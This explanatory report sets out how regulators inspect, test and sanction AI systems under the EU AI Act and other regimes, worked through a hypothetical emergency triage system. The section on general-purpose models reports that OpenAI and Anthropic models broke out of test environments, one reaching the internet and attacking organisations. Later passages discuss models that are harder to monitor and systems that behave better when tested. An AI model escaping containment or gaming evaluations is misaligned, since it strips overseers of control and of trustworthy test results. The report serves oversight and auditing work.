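A national authority that wants the AI Office to act must name the company, describe the facts and the rules it thinks the company broke, and give "well-founded and sufficient reasons" for its suspicion. That standard sounds stricter than the "reasonable grounds" the AI Office itself needs. Another paragraph of the amendment requires only a "reason to suspect", but an authority would be wise to meet the stricter wording.

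A provider can delete evidence during the four months the AI Office has to answer an authority's request. If the authority sends its request on 1 July and gets an answer on 1 November, the provider may already have deleted its logs from before May, because it has to keep them for only six months. The authority should ask for a retention order in the same letter.

### General-purpose models and the requests of autumn 2026

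The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, as distinct from the systems built on them. Article 91 lets it demand the documentation that providers must keep and "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance (Orrick, 2024). It can do this without suspecting a breach. Under Article 92, it can also evaluate the model itself, either because the information is insufficient or to investigate risks on a European scale.

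The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators access to source code, weights and the computers that host the model. The Commission can ask for all the access that the provider's own employees have, and for more if the evaluation needs it. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which stops the provider from learning the test questions. However, neither article lets Commission officials enter or search the provider's premises. A national authority can search a triage provider's premises, but it has to justify any request for code.

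The Commission first used these powers in August 2026, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests. In October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among them.

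OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Commission's page *AI scientific panel* records that it also convened its panel of independent scientists on 9 October to discuss such incidents.

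In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. By 6 December it was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could begin in December or January. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

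Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks from development as well as from sale and use. The exemption looks strong for a model that a company never released, but much weaker for one it was already selling. The Commission can hardly tell which case applies until it knows which models were involved, so a company has a better argument for using the exemption to contest a fine than to refuse a request for information.

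The answers are still the companies' own accounts. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, asks the Commission to build the capacity to verify what developers tell it and, if necessary, to move on to evaluations and fines. The Commission may not have enough staff for that. In June, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, and each of the 30 or so companies may send thousands of pages.

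### South Korea and the United States

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has a lower threshold. Under Article 40, the science ministry can demand materials or send officials to investigate when it finds or suspects a breach, or when somebody reports one. Officials may enter a company's premises and inspect its books and documents. A single complaint can therefore be enough, and companies worry that a competitor could file one.

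South Korea's general law on administrative investigations softens the rule by normally requiring written notice seven days before a visit, unless the company might destroy evidence. The ministry has also said that for at least the first year it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as a death, and will hold back on fines.

Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may enter a medical device manufacturing site at any reasonable time, even without a complaint, once they have shown their credentials and handed over a written notice. The FDA selects sites by risk, and it may request records before a visit or instead of one. A company that refuses an inspection commits an offence, and the FDA can treat its devices as illegal to sell. The law excludes financial and pricing data from inspections.

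Routine inspections suit high-risk AI because they don't imply that the regulator suspects a problem. If every triage provider can expect a visit every few years, customers and journalists can't infer from a visit that the system is faulty. However, the FDA's model needs many inspectors, and Germany's main AI authority expects to have few.

### Surprise, secrecy and the right to be heard

The best argument for unannounced visits is that an engineer can delete a damaging test result in seconds, from another country. Faulty physical products are harder to hide because someone would have to move a warehouse full of them.

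If an authority raided every system that its first screen flagged, about three out of four raids would be on providers whose systems were sound. A raid can frighten customers away even if officials find nothing. It is also a poor way to measure sensitivity, since the hospitals already have the records. An authority should secure those first, because the provider usually can't delete them. A surprise raid is most useful for finding out what the company knew, for example whether managers saw poor results for patients over 80 and left them out of the documentation.

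Trade secrets don't justify withholding material from the authority, but they do call for careful handling. Under Article 74, the Act's confidentiality rules cover everything that authorities obtain. Officials can further reduce the risk of leaks by reading source code on the provider's premises instead of taking a copy. Outside experts are a more likely source of leaks, since they may also work for competitors. For evaluations of general-purpose models, the Commission must consider an expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. National authorities could reasonably do the same. They can also ask the Commission's scientific panel for support under the panel's rules, which are on EUR-Lex.

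Article 18 of the 2019 regulation, reproduced on the UK's legislation website as *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), also gives companies at least ten working days to comment before an authority takes a measure, unless the matter is urgent. On a literal reading, a measure could include the decision to inspect, which would make an unannounced inspection impossible. It makes more sense to apply the rule to what the authority does with its findings.

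A hearing at that stage can prevent mistakes, because the provider may be able to show that the hospital was running an outdated version. But it also delays action. If the triage system misses an extra 200 urgent patients a month, it will miss about 90 more during a two-week delay. In that case, the authority should use the exception for urgent cases and hear the provider afterwards.

A provider of a general-purpose model gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and it can't see the case file until it receives those findings. This sequence protects the evidence, because the provider learns what the Commission has only after the Commission has secured it.

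The table below is a guide to the strongest step that each level of evidence would normally justify. Authorities have a lot of legal discretion and could take some of these steps on weaker evidence. The last two levels support different steps, so a failure that nobody can explain does not by itself justify a raid.

| Evidence | Example | Strongest step |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of a fault, but errors could do serious harm | A triage system that nobody has complained about | Check of documents and a sample bought under a cover identity |
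| One credible but unconfirmed report | A doctor links a death to a low priority score | Binding order for information and logs |
| A signal confirmed on fresh data | Sensitivity is 80% at several hospitals, not the declared 90% | Full evaluation, with access to training and test data |
| Signs of concealment | An employee reports that managers are deleting results for patients over 80 | Unannounced visit to copy records and question staff |
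| A failure that tests, data and documents cannot explain | The system does well on invented patients and badly on real ones | Reasoned request for source code |

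## Testing the system during an inspection

The authority suspects the triage system because its sensitivity in hospital records is 80%, not the declared 90%. But those records may contain wrong diagnoses, or the hospital may have been running old software. To find out whether the system itself is deficient, officials have to test it under controlled conditions.

Reading the provider's test reports cannot replace testing the system. Several of the robustness checks that Buscemi and colleagues list for the AI Act establish only whether the provider has carried out stress tests or simulated attacks. A provider could pass these checks even if, for example, its tests included nobody over 75.

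### A protocol for the test

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, derived 44 requirements for robustness audits from 74 studies and a survey of 128 practitioners. They have not yet tried the requirements in real audits, but their starting point is sound. An audit needs a specific claim that names the system, the conditions and the result that counts as acceptable. For the triage system, an authority could proceed as follows:

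1. Fix the claim, for example "version 4.2 identifies at least 90% of urgent adult patients in general emergency departments".
2. Confirm that the version under test is the one the hospital uses.
3. Choose or build test data that the provider has not seen, such as records of patients who arrived after it finished this version.
4. Write down the pass rule, the number of cases and the patient groups before anyone runs the test.
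5. Run the system on every case, and record its settings and the version of any testing software.
6. Calculate the results for all patients together and for each group.
7. Send the provider the results, including the individual errors, and consider its reply.
8. Preserve the software, test data, outputs and pass rule, so that a court or another authority can repeat the test.

If the software is installed at the hospital, officials can check the version by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents that change if the file changes. The settings need a separate check, because two hospitals can run identical files with different thresholds for urgent care. If the system runs on the provider's servers, officials can take 200 patients from the hospital's logs, enter the same data into the test version and compare the scores. If 30 of them differ, officials are probably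 testing the wrong version.

Test data also need reliable labels. Two doctors who haven't seen the scores should decide independently which patients were urgent, and a third should settle disagreements. If a system is right for 95% of patients but 2% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy will be about 93%.

The provider may well find real mistakes in the labels when it replies. But if doctors re-examine only the cases that counted as errors, every correction will favour the provider. They should also re-examine a random sample of the cases that counted as correct, without knowing how any case was counted.

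### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the provider claims that its system sends fewer than 1% of patients with sepsis to the back of the queue. If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no failures among n patients would be 0.99ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower, the authority needs that chance to be 5% or less:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The system therefore has to handle 299 patients with sepsis without a failure. To allow one failure, the authority needs 473 patients. They have to be different patients, because 299 small variations on one record show little about how the system handles anyone else.

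Failing this test does not prove a system is deficient. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would still have a 78% chance of failing at least once in 299 cases, so a single failure is a reason to run a larger test.

To prove a shortfall, the authority needs a different calculation. Suppose a competing system has a declared accuracy of 95%, meaning that it puts 95% of patients in the right priority group, and the authority suspects that the true figure is 92%. It accepts a 5% risk of wrongly finding a shortfall in a sound system, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. (Statisticians call the second figure the test's power.) The standard formula gives

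n = {[1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.92 × 0.08)] ÷ (0.95 − 0.92)}² ≈ 383

where 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.842 to the 80% power. Among 383 labelled cases, a system with 95% accuracy makes about 19 errors on average, and one with 92% accuracy about 31. The authority would find a shortfall if there were 27 or more.

Larger falls take far fewer patients to detect. For the original triage system, whose sensitivity seems to have fallen from 90% to 80%, 69 urgent patients would be enough. But sensitivity is measured only on urgent patients, so if one patient in ten is urgent, doctors would have to review about 690 records to find them.

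Testing subgroups multiplies these numbers. With four age groups and two sexes, there are eight groups to test:

| Test | One group | Eight groups |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the failure rate is below 1%, with no failures allowed | 299 | 2,392 |
| Detect a fall from 95% to 92% | 383 | 3,064 |
| The same, with a 5% risk of any false finding across all groups | 383 | 5,312 |

The last row is higher because eight separate tests, each with a 5% risk, have a 34% chance of producing at least one false finding. The first row has the opposite problem, because a system with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would get through all eight groups without a failure only 9% of the time. An authority should therefore pick two or three groups that it has a reason to worry about, such as patients over 85. If they are 4% of all patients, a random sample would need about 9,600 patients to include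 383 of them. The authority can review far fewer records by selecting them by age and then weighting each group by its real share when calculating the overall figure.

Sequential testing can reduce the work by letting officials stop as soon as the evidence is clear. To test for a fall in accuracy from 95% to 92% using the method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, officials keep a running score. Each right answer subtracts 1 point and each error adds 14.6. They find a shortfall if the score reaches 86.4, and stop without finding one if it drops to −48.6, as it would if the first 49 answers were all right. On average, the test takes about 190 cases if the system is as accurate as declared and about 250 if its accuracy is 92%.

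Some runs need more than 383 cases, so the authority should set a maximum. It also has to fix the stopping points beforehand, because checking an ordinary test after every answer would produce far more false findings. Stopping early also leaves fewer cases in each subgroup.

### What each level of access can reveal

After an incident, outside regulators typically have only "black-box" access, which means they can enter cases and see the answers, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). A hospital usually has more, including logs and settings, and the provider has everything. EU authorities can also demand documents and data sets and, under stricter conditions, source code. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls access to this kind of material "outside-the-box" because it is separate from access to the model.

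| Access | What officials could find in the triage system | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Error rates for each group, and inputs that change the answer | The cause of an error, or a fault that only rare inputs trigger |
| Queries, data and documentation | Too few older patients in training, the same patients in the training and test sets, or results the provider left out | A harmful pattern that the model learned and nobody documented |
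| Full access to the model | Which internal signals drive a score, and whether a reported answer is genuine | Failures that depend on how nurses use the scores |

More access does not improve every test. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of a model they could see. In the first task, the auditors estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups. More queries generally cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, but access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the classifier's answers already show the difference between the groups.

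In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the classifier's answer to a different input. Auditors who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.50), however many queries they made. Seeing the raw score and all the internal layers raised the AUROC by about 0.19 on average. The classifiers had only five inputs, so the exact figures won't apply to a triage system. But an authority that tests through a provider's website has the same problem, because it can measure error rates without knowing whether the answers are genuine. Running the software on the authority's or the hospital's own computers removes most of that risk.

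The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. An auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer achieved an AUROC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 of an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. But when Goyal and colleagues tested the best-equipped auditors on new kinds of lie, their average AUROC dropped from 0.99 to 0.67. An authority shouldn't rely on a lie detector for kinds of deception it hasn't been tested on.

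Partial access can be a useful compromise. A recruitment system that uses a language model may score the same CV differently from run to run. An official can enter the CV 50 times or, with partial access, ask for the probabilities the model assigns to each possible output. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that these probabilities can give more accurate estimates than repeated sampling.

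Besides restricting technical access, companies can limit which questions investigators address and what they publish. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the researchers' report. A regulator with legal powers should choose its own questions and decide what to publish.

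### When a system behaves differently under test

A system may do better in a test than in ordinary use because somebody programmed it to, as Volkswagen did, or because the provider gave inspectors a better version. Some AI models may also pick up cues that they are being tested, even though nobody planned it. In each case, a good test result is weak evidence of what happens to patients.

Officials can check whether the provider's official test interface runs the same version that customers get. One way is to buy an account under a cover identity and enter the same 500 cases through both. They don't need to know the right answers, because the same version should give the same scores in both places. If the scores differ, officials should first rule out innocent causes, such as an update that has reached only some customers.

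This comparison won't catch a system that recognises invented patients, since it would behave well in both places. To catch one, the authority needs field data from real patients. If sensitivity is 92% in the test but 80% in the hospital's records, officials can rerun the hospital's logged cases in the test environment. If the scores match the logs, the system handles those cases the same way in both places, and the gap probably comes from the choice of test cases or from the labels. If they don't match, the system's version, settings or behaviour differs between the test environment and the hospital.

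Version checks are most useful when the provider can't predict them. An authority could compare hashes on the day of the test and again a month later, without notice.

### Who can do the testing

An authority with its own laboratory can keep test data secret and reuse them, but few small countries could justify the cost. *Article 84* of the EU AI Act therefore requires the European Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures" to test systems for authorities, develop new methods and give independent technical advice. Their purpose, under *Recital 152*, is to reinforce the capacities of member states. Article 84 has applied since August 2026 but sets no deadline for the designation.

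Notified bodies know how to assess products, but providers pay them for assessments before sale, and a body that certified the triage system would be checking its own work. Few notified bodies are likely to have experience with recruitment or credit scoring, where providers assess their own systems.

University groups often have the best specialists and good contacts with hospitals, but they may also receive research money from the provider, and they will want to publish. A contract should settle the terms on funding and publication before the group sees any confidential data. Whoever runs the test, the authority should write the claim to be tested and the rule for passing, because these determine which failures count.

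### Public testing of face recognition

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a public test of face recognition that any developer can enter. The verification track tests how well software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. The identification track tests how well it searches for one face in a large collection, as police investigators do.

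Developers send NIST pre-compiled software, and NIST runs it on photographs that developers have not seen, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). Testing is continuous, but NIST accepts only one submission from each developer every four months in the main tracks, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016). This limit makes it harder to tune software to the test by trial and error.

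These tests have to be very large because some errors are so rare. For one comparison of demographic groups, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* sets each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matches 3 in 100,000 pairs of different people. Showing that a false-match rate is below that level takes about 100,000 independent comparisons without an error, by the same calculation that gave 299 cases above. A 2019 NIST report on identification used more than 30 million photographs of 14.4 million people.

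NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* describes an identification test with eight groups, defined by sex and region of birth. The software searches a collection of about 350,000 people. In one example, it falsely matched East Asian women about 200 times as often as European women. The collection contains 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which creates more chances for a false match but explains only a small part of the difference. NIST warns that these rates do not apply to other collections.

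The best face recognition algorithms now score similarly on NIST's older verification tests, according to an August report (Singal, 2026, *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*). The September update still found differences between demographic groups (Singal, 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*). In October, NIST began requiring new entrants in the identification track to reach a minimum accuracy in verification first (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*).

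Inspectors can compare a system's error rate with public test results. Biometric Update reports that an algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs, in a track with more than 350 entries, failed to match 1.08% of genuine pairs. A border system that misses 5% on similar photographs performs clearly worse. But poor lighting at a real border can raise the miss rate, and the software a developer submitted may differ from the product it sold. Companies also advertise their best results. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced "top performance" in the identification test, but a buyer can learn little from that about the other categories.

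The Union testing structures could run a similar test for triage, using secret records from hospitals in several countries. It would cost more per case than NIST's test, because doctors would have to judge whether each patient was urgent, whereas NIST usually knows who is in a photograph.

### Systems that change every week

In its public tests, NIST treats a developer's two latest algorithms as new and may not run earlier ones on new photographs. An airport that hasn't updated its software may therefore have only an old result to rely on.

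If a system changes every week, testing each version on 383 fresh cases would take 19,916 labelled cases a year. At ten minutes a case, that would occupy about two officials full time for one product.

Comparing versions takes less work than testing each one in full. Suppose the authority has fully tested one version and keeps 1,000 of the cases. If a new version gives the same answer on 980 of them, its accuracy on those cases can differ by at most two percentage points, and only the 20 changed answers need checking. Officials should still look at who the 20 patients are, because they could all be over 85. They should also compare each version with the last one they fully tested, not with the previous week's. They need to add new patients regularly, because stored cases won't reveal a change in the population.

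If a system learns continuously, the authority has to test a frozen copy and date the result. The version that contributed to a death may no longer exist by the time officials arrive, so providers should save dated copies. Officials can also test the updating process, for instance by training the frozen copy on a week's worth of deliberately wrong labels to see whether the provider's safeguards reject the update.

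Copies of the same product can also differ between hospitals. In Ferrario's hypothetical case, one hospital's engineers changed their copy of the triage system. Ferrario argues that the AI Act has no clear test for when two copies count as the same system. He proposes treating them as the same if they have the same function, performance requirements and level of performance. An authority could check this by running the same 1,000 cases through several hospitals' copies before applying one hospital's result to the rest.

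Owotogbe and colleagues recommend a new assessment when the data, users, attacks, model or conditions of use change. For the triage system, the authority could specify which changes count when it issues the test result. The result might lapse if a new version changes more than 2% of answers, if the share of patients over 75 rises by ten percentage points, or if a hospital changes the threshold for urgent care. It should also lapse after a fixed period, perhaps a year, because some changes will go unnoticed.

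If a provider updates its system faster than officials can finish a test, the authority can ask the provider to keep one version in use for a few weeks, except for urgent safety fixes. A provider that cannot do this will also struggle to say which version its declared accuracy applies to.

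## Issuing warnings, restrictions and recalls

Suppose the authority's test shows that version 4.2 of the triage system identifies 95% of urgent patients under 75 but only 70% of older ones. Hospitals in six EU countries use it. The authority has to decide whom to tell and what to order.

### From a private notice to a recall

The steps below run roughly from mildest to strongest. An authority can skip some of them or take several at once.

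| Step | What it could mean for the triage system | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Private notice to the provider | A letter with the test results and a request for an explanation | The evidence is weak, or the provider can fix the fault quickly |
| Formal warning | A decision that the provider broke a rule | The breach is proven but minor |
| Notice to deployers | An email to every hospital that runs version 4.2 | Hospitals can protect patients at once |
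| Alert to other authorities | A notice to the other five countries | The product is in use abroad |
| Public warning | A statement to the press | The authority can't reach the people at risk directly |
| Restriction | Hospitals may use the system only for patients under 75 | The fault affects a group that staff can easily identify |
| Withdrawal | The provider stops selling the system | New customers would get the same fault |
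| Recall | The provider disables the system in every hospital | Nothing milder removes a serious risk |

Withdrawal does not protect hospitals that already have the system. Under the AI Act, a recall can mean either returning a system or disabling it, so a provider that runs the software on its own servers could recall it within minutes.

A formal warning is a penalty under Article 99 of the Act, which requires member states to lay down penalties and other enforcement measures. The 2026 wording, published by the Future of Life Institute, lists "administrative fines, warnings and non-monetary measures". The 2024 wording, which Springlex's *Article 99 Penalties* reproduces, already included warnings, and the amendment added the fines. Because such a warning presupposes an infringement, an authority can't issue one on suspicion alone, and hospitals may never hear of it.

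Article 16 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the general law on checking products after sale, limits when authorities may use mild measures. An authority may do no more than make a provider label a product or warn its users only if the product is dangerous "only in certain conditions or only to certain end users". The triage system probably qualifies because its fault affects older patients. If it missed patients of every age, the authority would have to order a repair or stop sales.

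If the risk is serious, the authority must ban sales or, when nothing else would remove the risk, have the product withdrawn or recalled. It must judge seriousness from the hazard and its likelihood, and a safer competing product is not enough to make a risk serious. If no other measure is effective, the authority can also require an online product to show users a warning when they open it. Nurses who use the triage system through a browser would be more likely to notice a warning on the login page than one emailed to the hospital's management.

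### Article 79 from finding to EU-wide ban

The European Commission's *Article 79* sets out what happens once an authority has found that a risky system breaches the Act. If the authority completed its evaluation on 1 March 2028 and the provider did nothing, the procedure could run as follows, ignoring public holidays:

| Date | Step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The authority sends the provider its findings | At least 10 working days to comment, unless the matter is urgent |
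| 16 March | It orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the system | At most 15 working days to comply |
| 7 April | It provisionally restricts or bans the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other states | Without undue delay |
| 7 July | If nobody has objected, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must act too | 3 months from notification |
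| 7 October | If somebody has objected, the Commission decides | 6 months from notification |

Fifteen working days is too short to collect data on older patients, retrain the model and test it. But in an afternoon the provider could switch off the score for patients over 75, then retrain the model later. It has to correct every copy it has sold in the EU, including those in countries where nobody has complained.

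The authority's notification must state which of these grounds apply, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu: a prohibited practice, a breach of the high-risk requirements, a breach of the transparency rules, or shortcomings in a harmonised standard. If the Commission finds the measure justified and attributes the failure to a standard, it must also start the procedure for objecting to that standard, under the European Commission's *Article 81*. A ban in one country could therefore lead to a better standard for every provider. If the Commission finds the measure unjustified, the country must withdraw it.

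A hospital in Madrid can keep using a system that is banned in Vienna until the three months are over or the Commission has settled an objection, unless the Spanish authority acts on its own findings. EU law is faster for consumer products, because the General Product Safety Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026) requires authorities to presume that a product is dangerous if another member state has decided so. The same presumption for high-risk AI would protect patients sooner, but one authority's mistake would also spread to 26 other countries. A reasonable compromise would be to presume danger only when the first authority has shared its test data, so that the others can check them.

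After a serious incident, the authority must take appropriate measures under Article 19 of the 2019 regulation within seven days of the provider's report, according to the text of Article 73 from the European Commission. Article 19 covers bans, withdrawals and recalls, but the provider normally has ten working days to comment first. To ban a system within seven days, the authority will therefore have to use the exception for urgent cases and promptly review its decision after hearing the provider.

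The AI Office has a separate procedure for the systems it supervises. It sends the company its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering. The company can offer commitments, such as having recruiters read every application its software rejects. The AI Office can make these binding and close the case, but may reopen it if the company breaks them or gave misleading information. It must publish its decisions on commitments and breaches and name the company, so other employers can learn about a fault in a recruitment system even if the case ends with commitments.

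### Dangerous systems that comply with the law

A system can meet every requirement and still be dangerous. Suppose the triage provider declared a sensitivity of 70% for older patients, explained this clearly in the instructions, and passed the official tests, but nurses in busy hospitals follow the score anyway and patients die. The European Commission's *Article 82* requires the authority to consult the bodies that protect fundamental rights and then order measures, even though the provider broke no rule.

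The authority must inform the Commission and the other countries immediately. The Commission reviews every such measure, even if nobody contests it. However, Article 82 sets no maximum period for the correction and no deadline for the Commission's decision. Providers therefore have less certainty than under Article 79, although they have a better claim to it because they followed the rules.

Article 82 covers only high-risk systems, so it will be of little use against a stand-alone triage system before December 2027. Until then, Article 16 of the 2019 regulation may be the strongest basis for acting, because it covers products "liable to compromise the health or safety of users" as well as products that break a specific rule. A provider could object that the users are the nurses, and that the system does not endanger them.

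### Alerts between authorities

Safety Gate, which has run since 2003, is the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous non-food products. Authorities sent a record 4,671 alerts through it in 2025, according to *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products* (European Commission, 2026). Cosmetics accounted for 36% of them and toys for 16%. A recital published by EUR-Lex explains that the system's rules also apply to products under EU harmonisation law. That law includes the AI Act.

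The Council of the European Union's *ANNEXES to the Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2024) sets out the operating rules. If Austria bans the triage system because of a serious risk, it sends a notice with a risk assessment and any test reports. Once the notice is complete, the Commission has four working days to check it and then publishes selected parts. Other countries report back if they look for the product, so Austria would learn which of them have it. A country that finds the product but takes no measure has to explain why. Authorities sent 5,794 follow-ups of this kind in 2025.

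If the risk is urgent, an authority can also notify other countries through Safety Gate of a measure it is still only considering. This is the closest Safety Gate comes to an early warning, and it suits AI well because other countries could check their own hospital records while the first authority is still hearing the provider.

The form is less suitable for software. It has fields for a barcode, a batch number and colour photographs of the packaging, but none for the settings on which a triage score depends. Officials would have to add the version, the threshold for urgent care and the patient groups at risk as other identifying information. Risks to fundamental rights may be even harder to report. The criteria for rating a risk include the environment, property and public security among the protected interests, but do not mention equal treatment. The list is not exhaustive, so it seems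 officials could issue an alert about a recruitment system that rejects women, but they would have little guidance on rating the risk.

The Commission's panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel needs reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires the panel to give its reasons and a simple majority of its members to agree. The Commission may then demand information or evaluate the model, but doesn't have to.

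A qualified alert warns the regulator, not the public. It could concern a language model on which dozens of recruitment systems depend, but not the triage system. The panel, appointed in June 2026, has so far worked less formally. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, and mentions no qualified alert.

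### Monitoring and early warning in China

Chinese law gives the state a broader duty to warn but covers individual products in less detail. The version of the Cybersecurity Law in force since January 2026 calls for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks, and an older chapter sets up a national system for monitoring and early warning. When the risk of a cybersecurity incident rises, provincial governments and higher authorities can order closer monitoring, have experts estimate the likely harm, and warn the public. These powers are much better suited to an attack on a hospital's network than to a triage system that gradually becomes less accurate.

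The national AI Safety Governance Framework is non-binding guidance. It recommends that authorities and companies track AI defects and incidents, share information about threats and prepare emergency plans.

The draft AI law by Zhang, Yang and colleagues and a model law by a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would go further by making public authorities responsible for AI-specific monitoring and early warning. Neither of these scholarly proposals has been enacted. Compared with Article 79, the Chinese provisions in force make it easier to warn early about a general danger, but they give the maker of a particular system no comparable timetable for correcting it or contesting a measure.

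### When to warn before there is proof

Authorities can issue an order under Article 79 only after finding that the system breaches the Act. They can notify hospitals earlier, because the 2019 regulation requires them to publish whatever they consider relevant to protecting users, within the limits of confidentiality. This leaves open how likely a deficiency has to be before such a notice is worthwhile.

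Let p be the probability that the deficiency is real, C the cost of a needless warning, and L the harm that a justified warning would prevent. Warning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × L. Warning is therefore better when

p > C ÷ (C + L)

If a needless warning costs €2 million, mostly in staff time and lost sales, and failing to warn about a real deficiency costs €20 million (L), the threshold is 2 ÷ 22, or about 9%. L should include only the harm that the warning would prevent. If nurses who reassess older patients still miss half of the extra cases, L falls to €10 million and the threshold rises to 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%.

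Each further step needs its own calculation, based on the costs and benefits it adds. Suppose a public warning, on top of the notice to hospitals, would cost another €10 million if there were no deficiency, because frightened patients would stay away from emergency departments. If the deficiency is real, the warning would prevent another €4 million of harm at clinics missing from the provider's customer list. The warning is then justified only if the probability of a deficiency is above 10 ÷ (10 + 4), or 71%. In the earlier screening example, that probability was about 25% after one positive test and 84% after two, so one positive test would justify the notice to hospitals, but the public warning would require two.

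An authority can also run another test before it decides whether to warn. With a 25% chance of a deficiency, warning immediately has an expected cost of €1.5 million. Suppose the harm builds up evenly over a year, and a second test would catch 80% of real deficiencies and wrongly flag 5% of sound systems. Testing first then has an expected cost of about €1.4 million if the test takes one month and about €1.7 million if it takes two, including the harm done during the test. In this example, the authority should test first if the test takes less than about five weeks, and otherwise warn immediately.

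### Costs that fall on different people or have no price

The rule adds up everyone's losses, even though a needless warning harms the provider and the hospitals, while a failure to warn harms patients. A loss of €2 million may be trivial for a large company but bankrupt a small one. The sum also treats a company's lost sales as equivalent to injuries of the same monetary value, which many people would reject. An authority that thinks harm to patients should count double can replace L with 2L in the formula, which lowers the threshold from 9% to about 5%. It should publish the weight it uses, because this is a political choice that others should be able to dispute.

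Officials who follow their own incentives will warn too late. A provider that loses customers over a false alarm will complain loudly and may sue, while the family of a patient whose condition the system missed may never learn that software was involved. Setting the threshold for warnings in writing before a case arises gives officials some protection when a warning turns out to be wrong.

The rule depends only on the ratio of L to C, so it works even for harms that nobody can convincingly price, such as a rejected job application or unequal treatment by race. An authority can estimate the ratio by asking how many needless warnings it would accept to avoid missing one real deficiency. If the answer is ten, the threshold is 1 in 11, the same 9% as before.

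If officials can't agree on a number, they can use a range. A range of 3 to 30 puts the threshold between 25% and about 3%. A recruitment system with a 40% chance of discriminating deserves a warning anywhere in that range. For a system with a 10% chance, the answer depends on which number they use, so the officials have to settle their disagreement.

### When switching a system off does more harm

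A deficient system can still be better than what replaces it. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 urgent patients a month, 600 of them over 75. Without the triage system, nurses identify 78% of urgent patients in both age groups.

| Choice | Missed patients over 75 | Missed younger patients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep using the system for everybody | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Switch it off | 132 | 88 | 220 |
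| Use it only for patients under 75 | 132 | 20 | 152 |

A recall would lead to 20 more missed patients a month than doing nothing, while a restriction by age would lead to 48 fewer. The authority can work this out only if it knows how well nurses perform without the software, so it should ask hospitals for that figure during the inspection. Staff may also be out of practice, or the hospital may have cut nursing posts when it bought the software. In either case, a recall needs a transition period, or at least a warning to hospitals to bring in extra staff.

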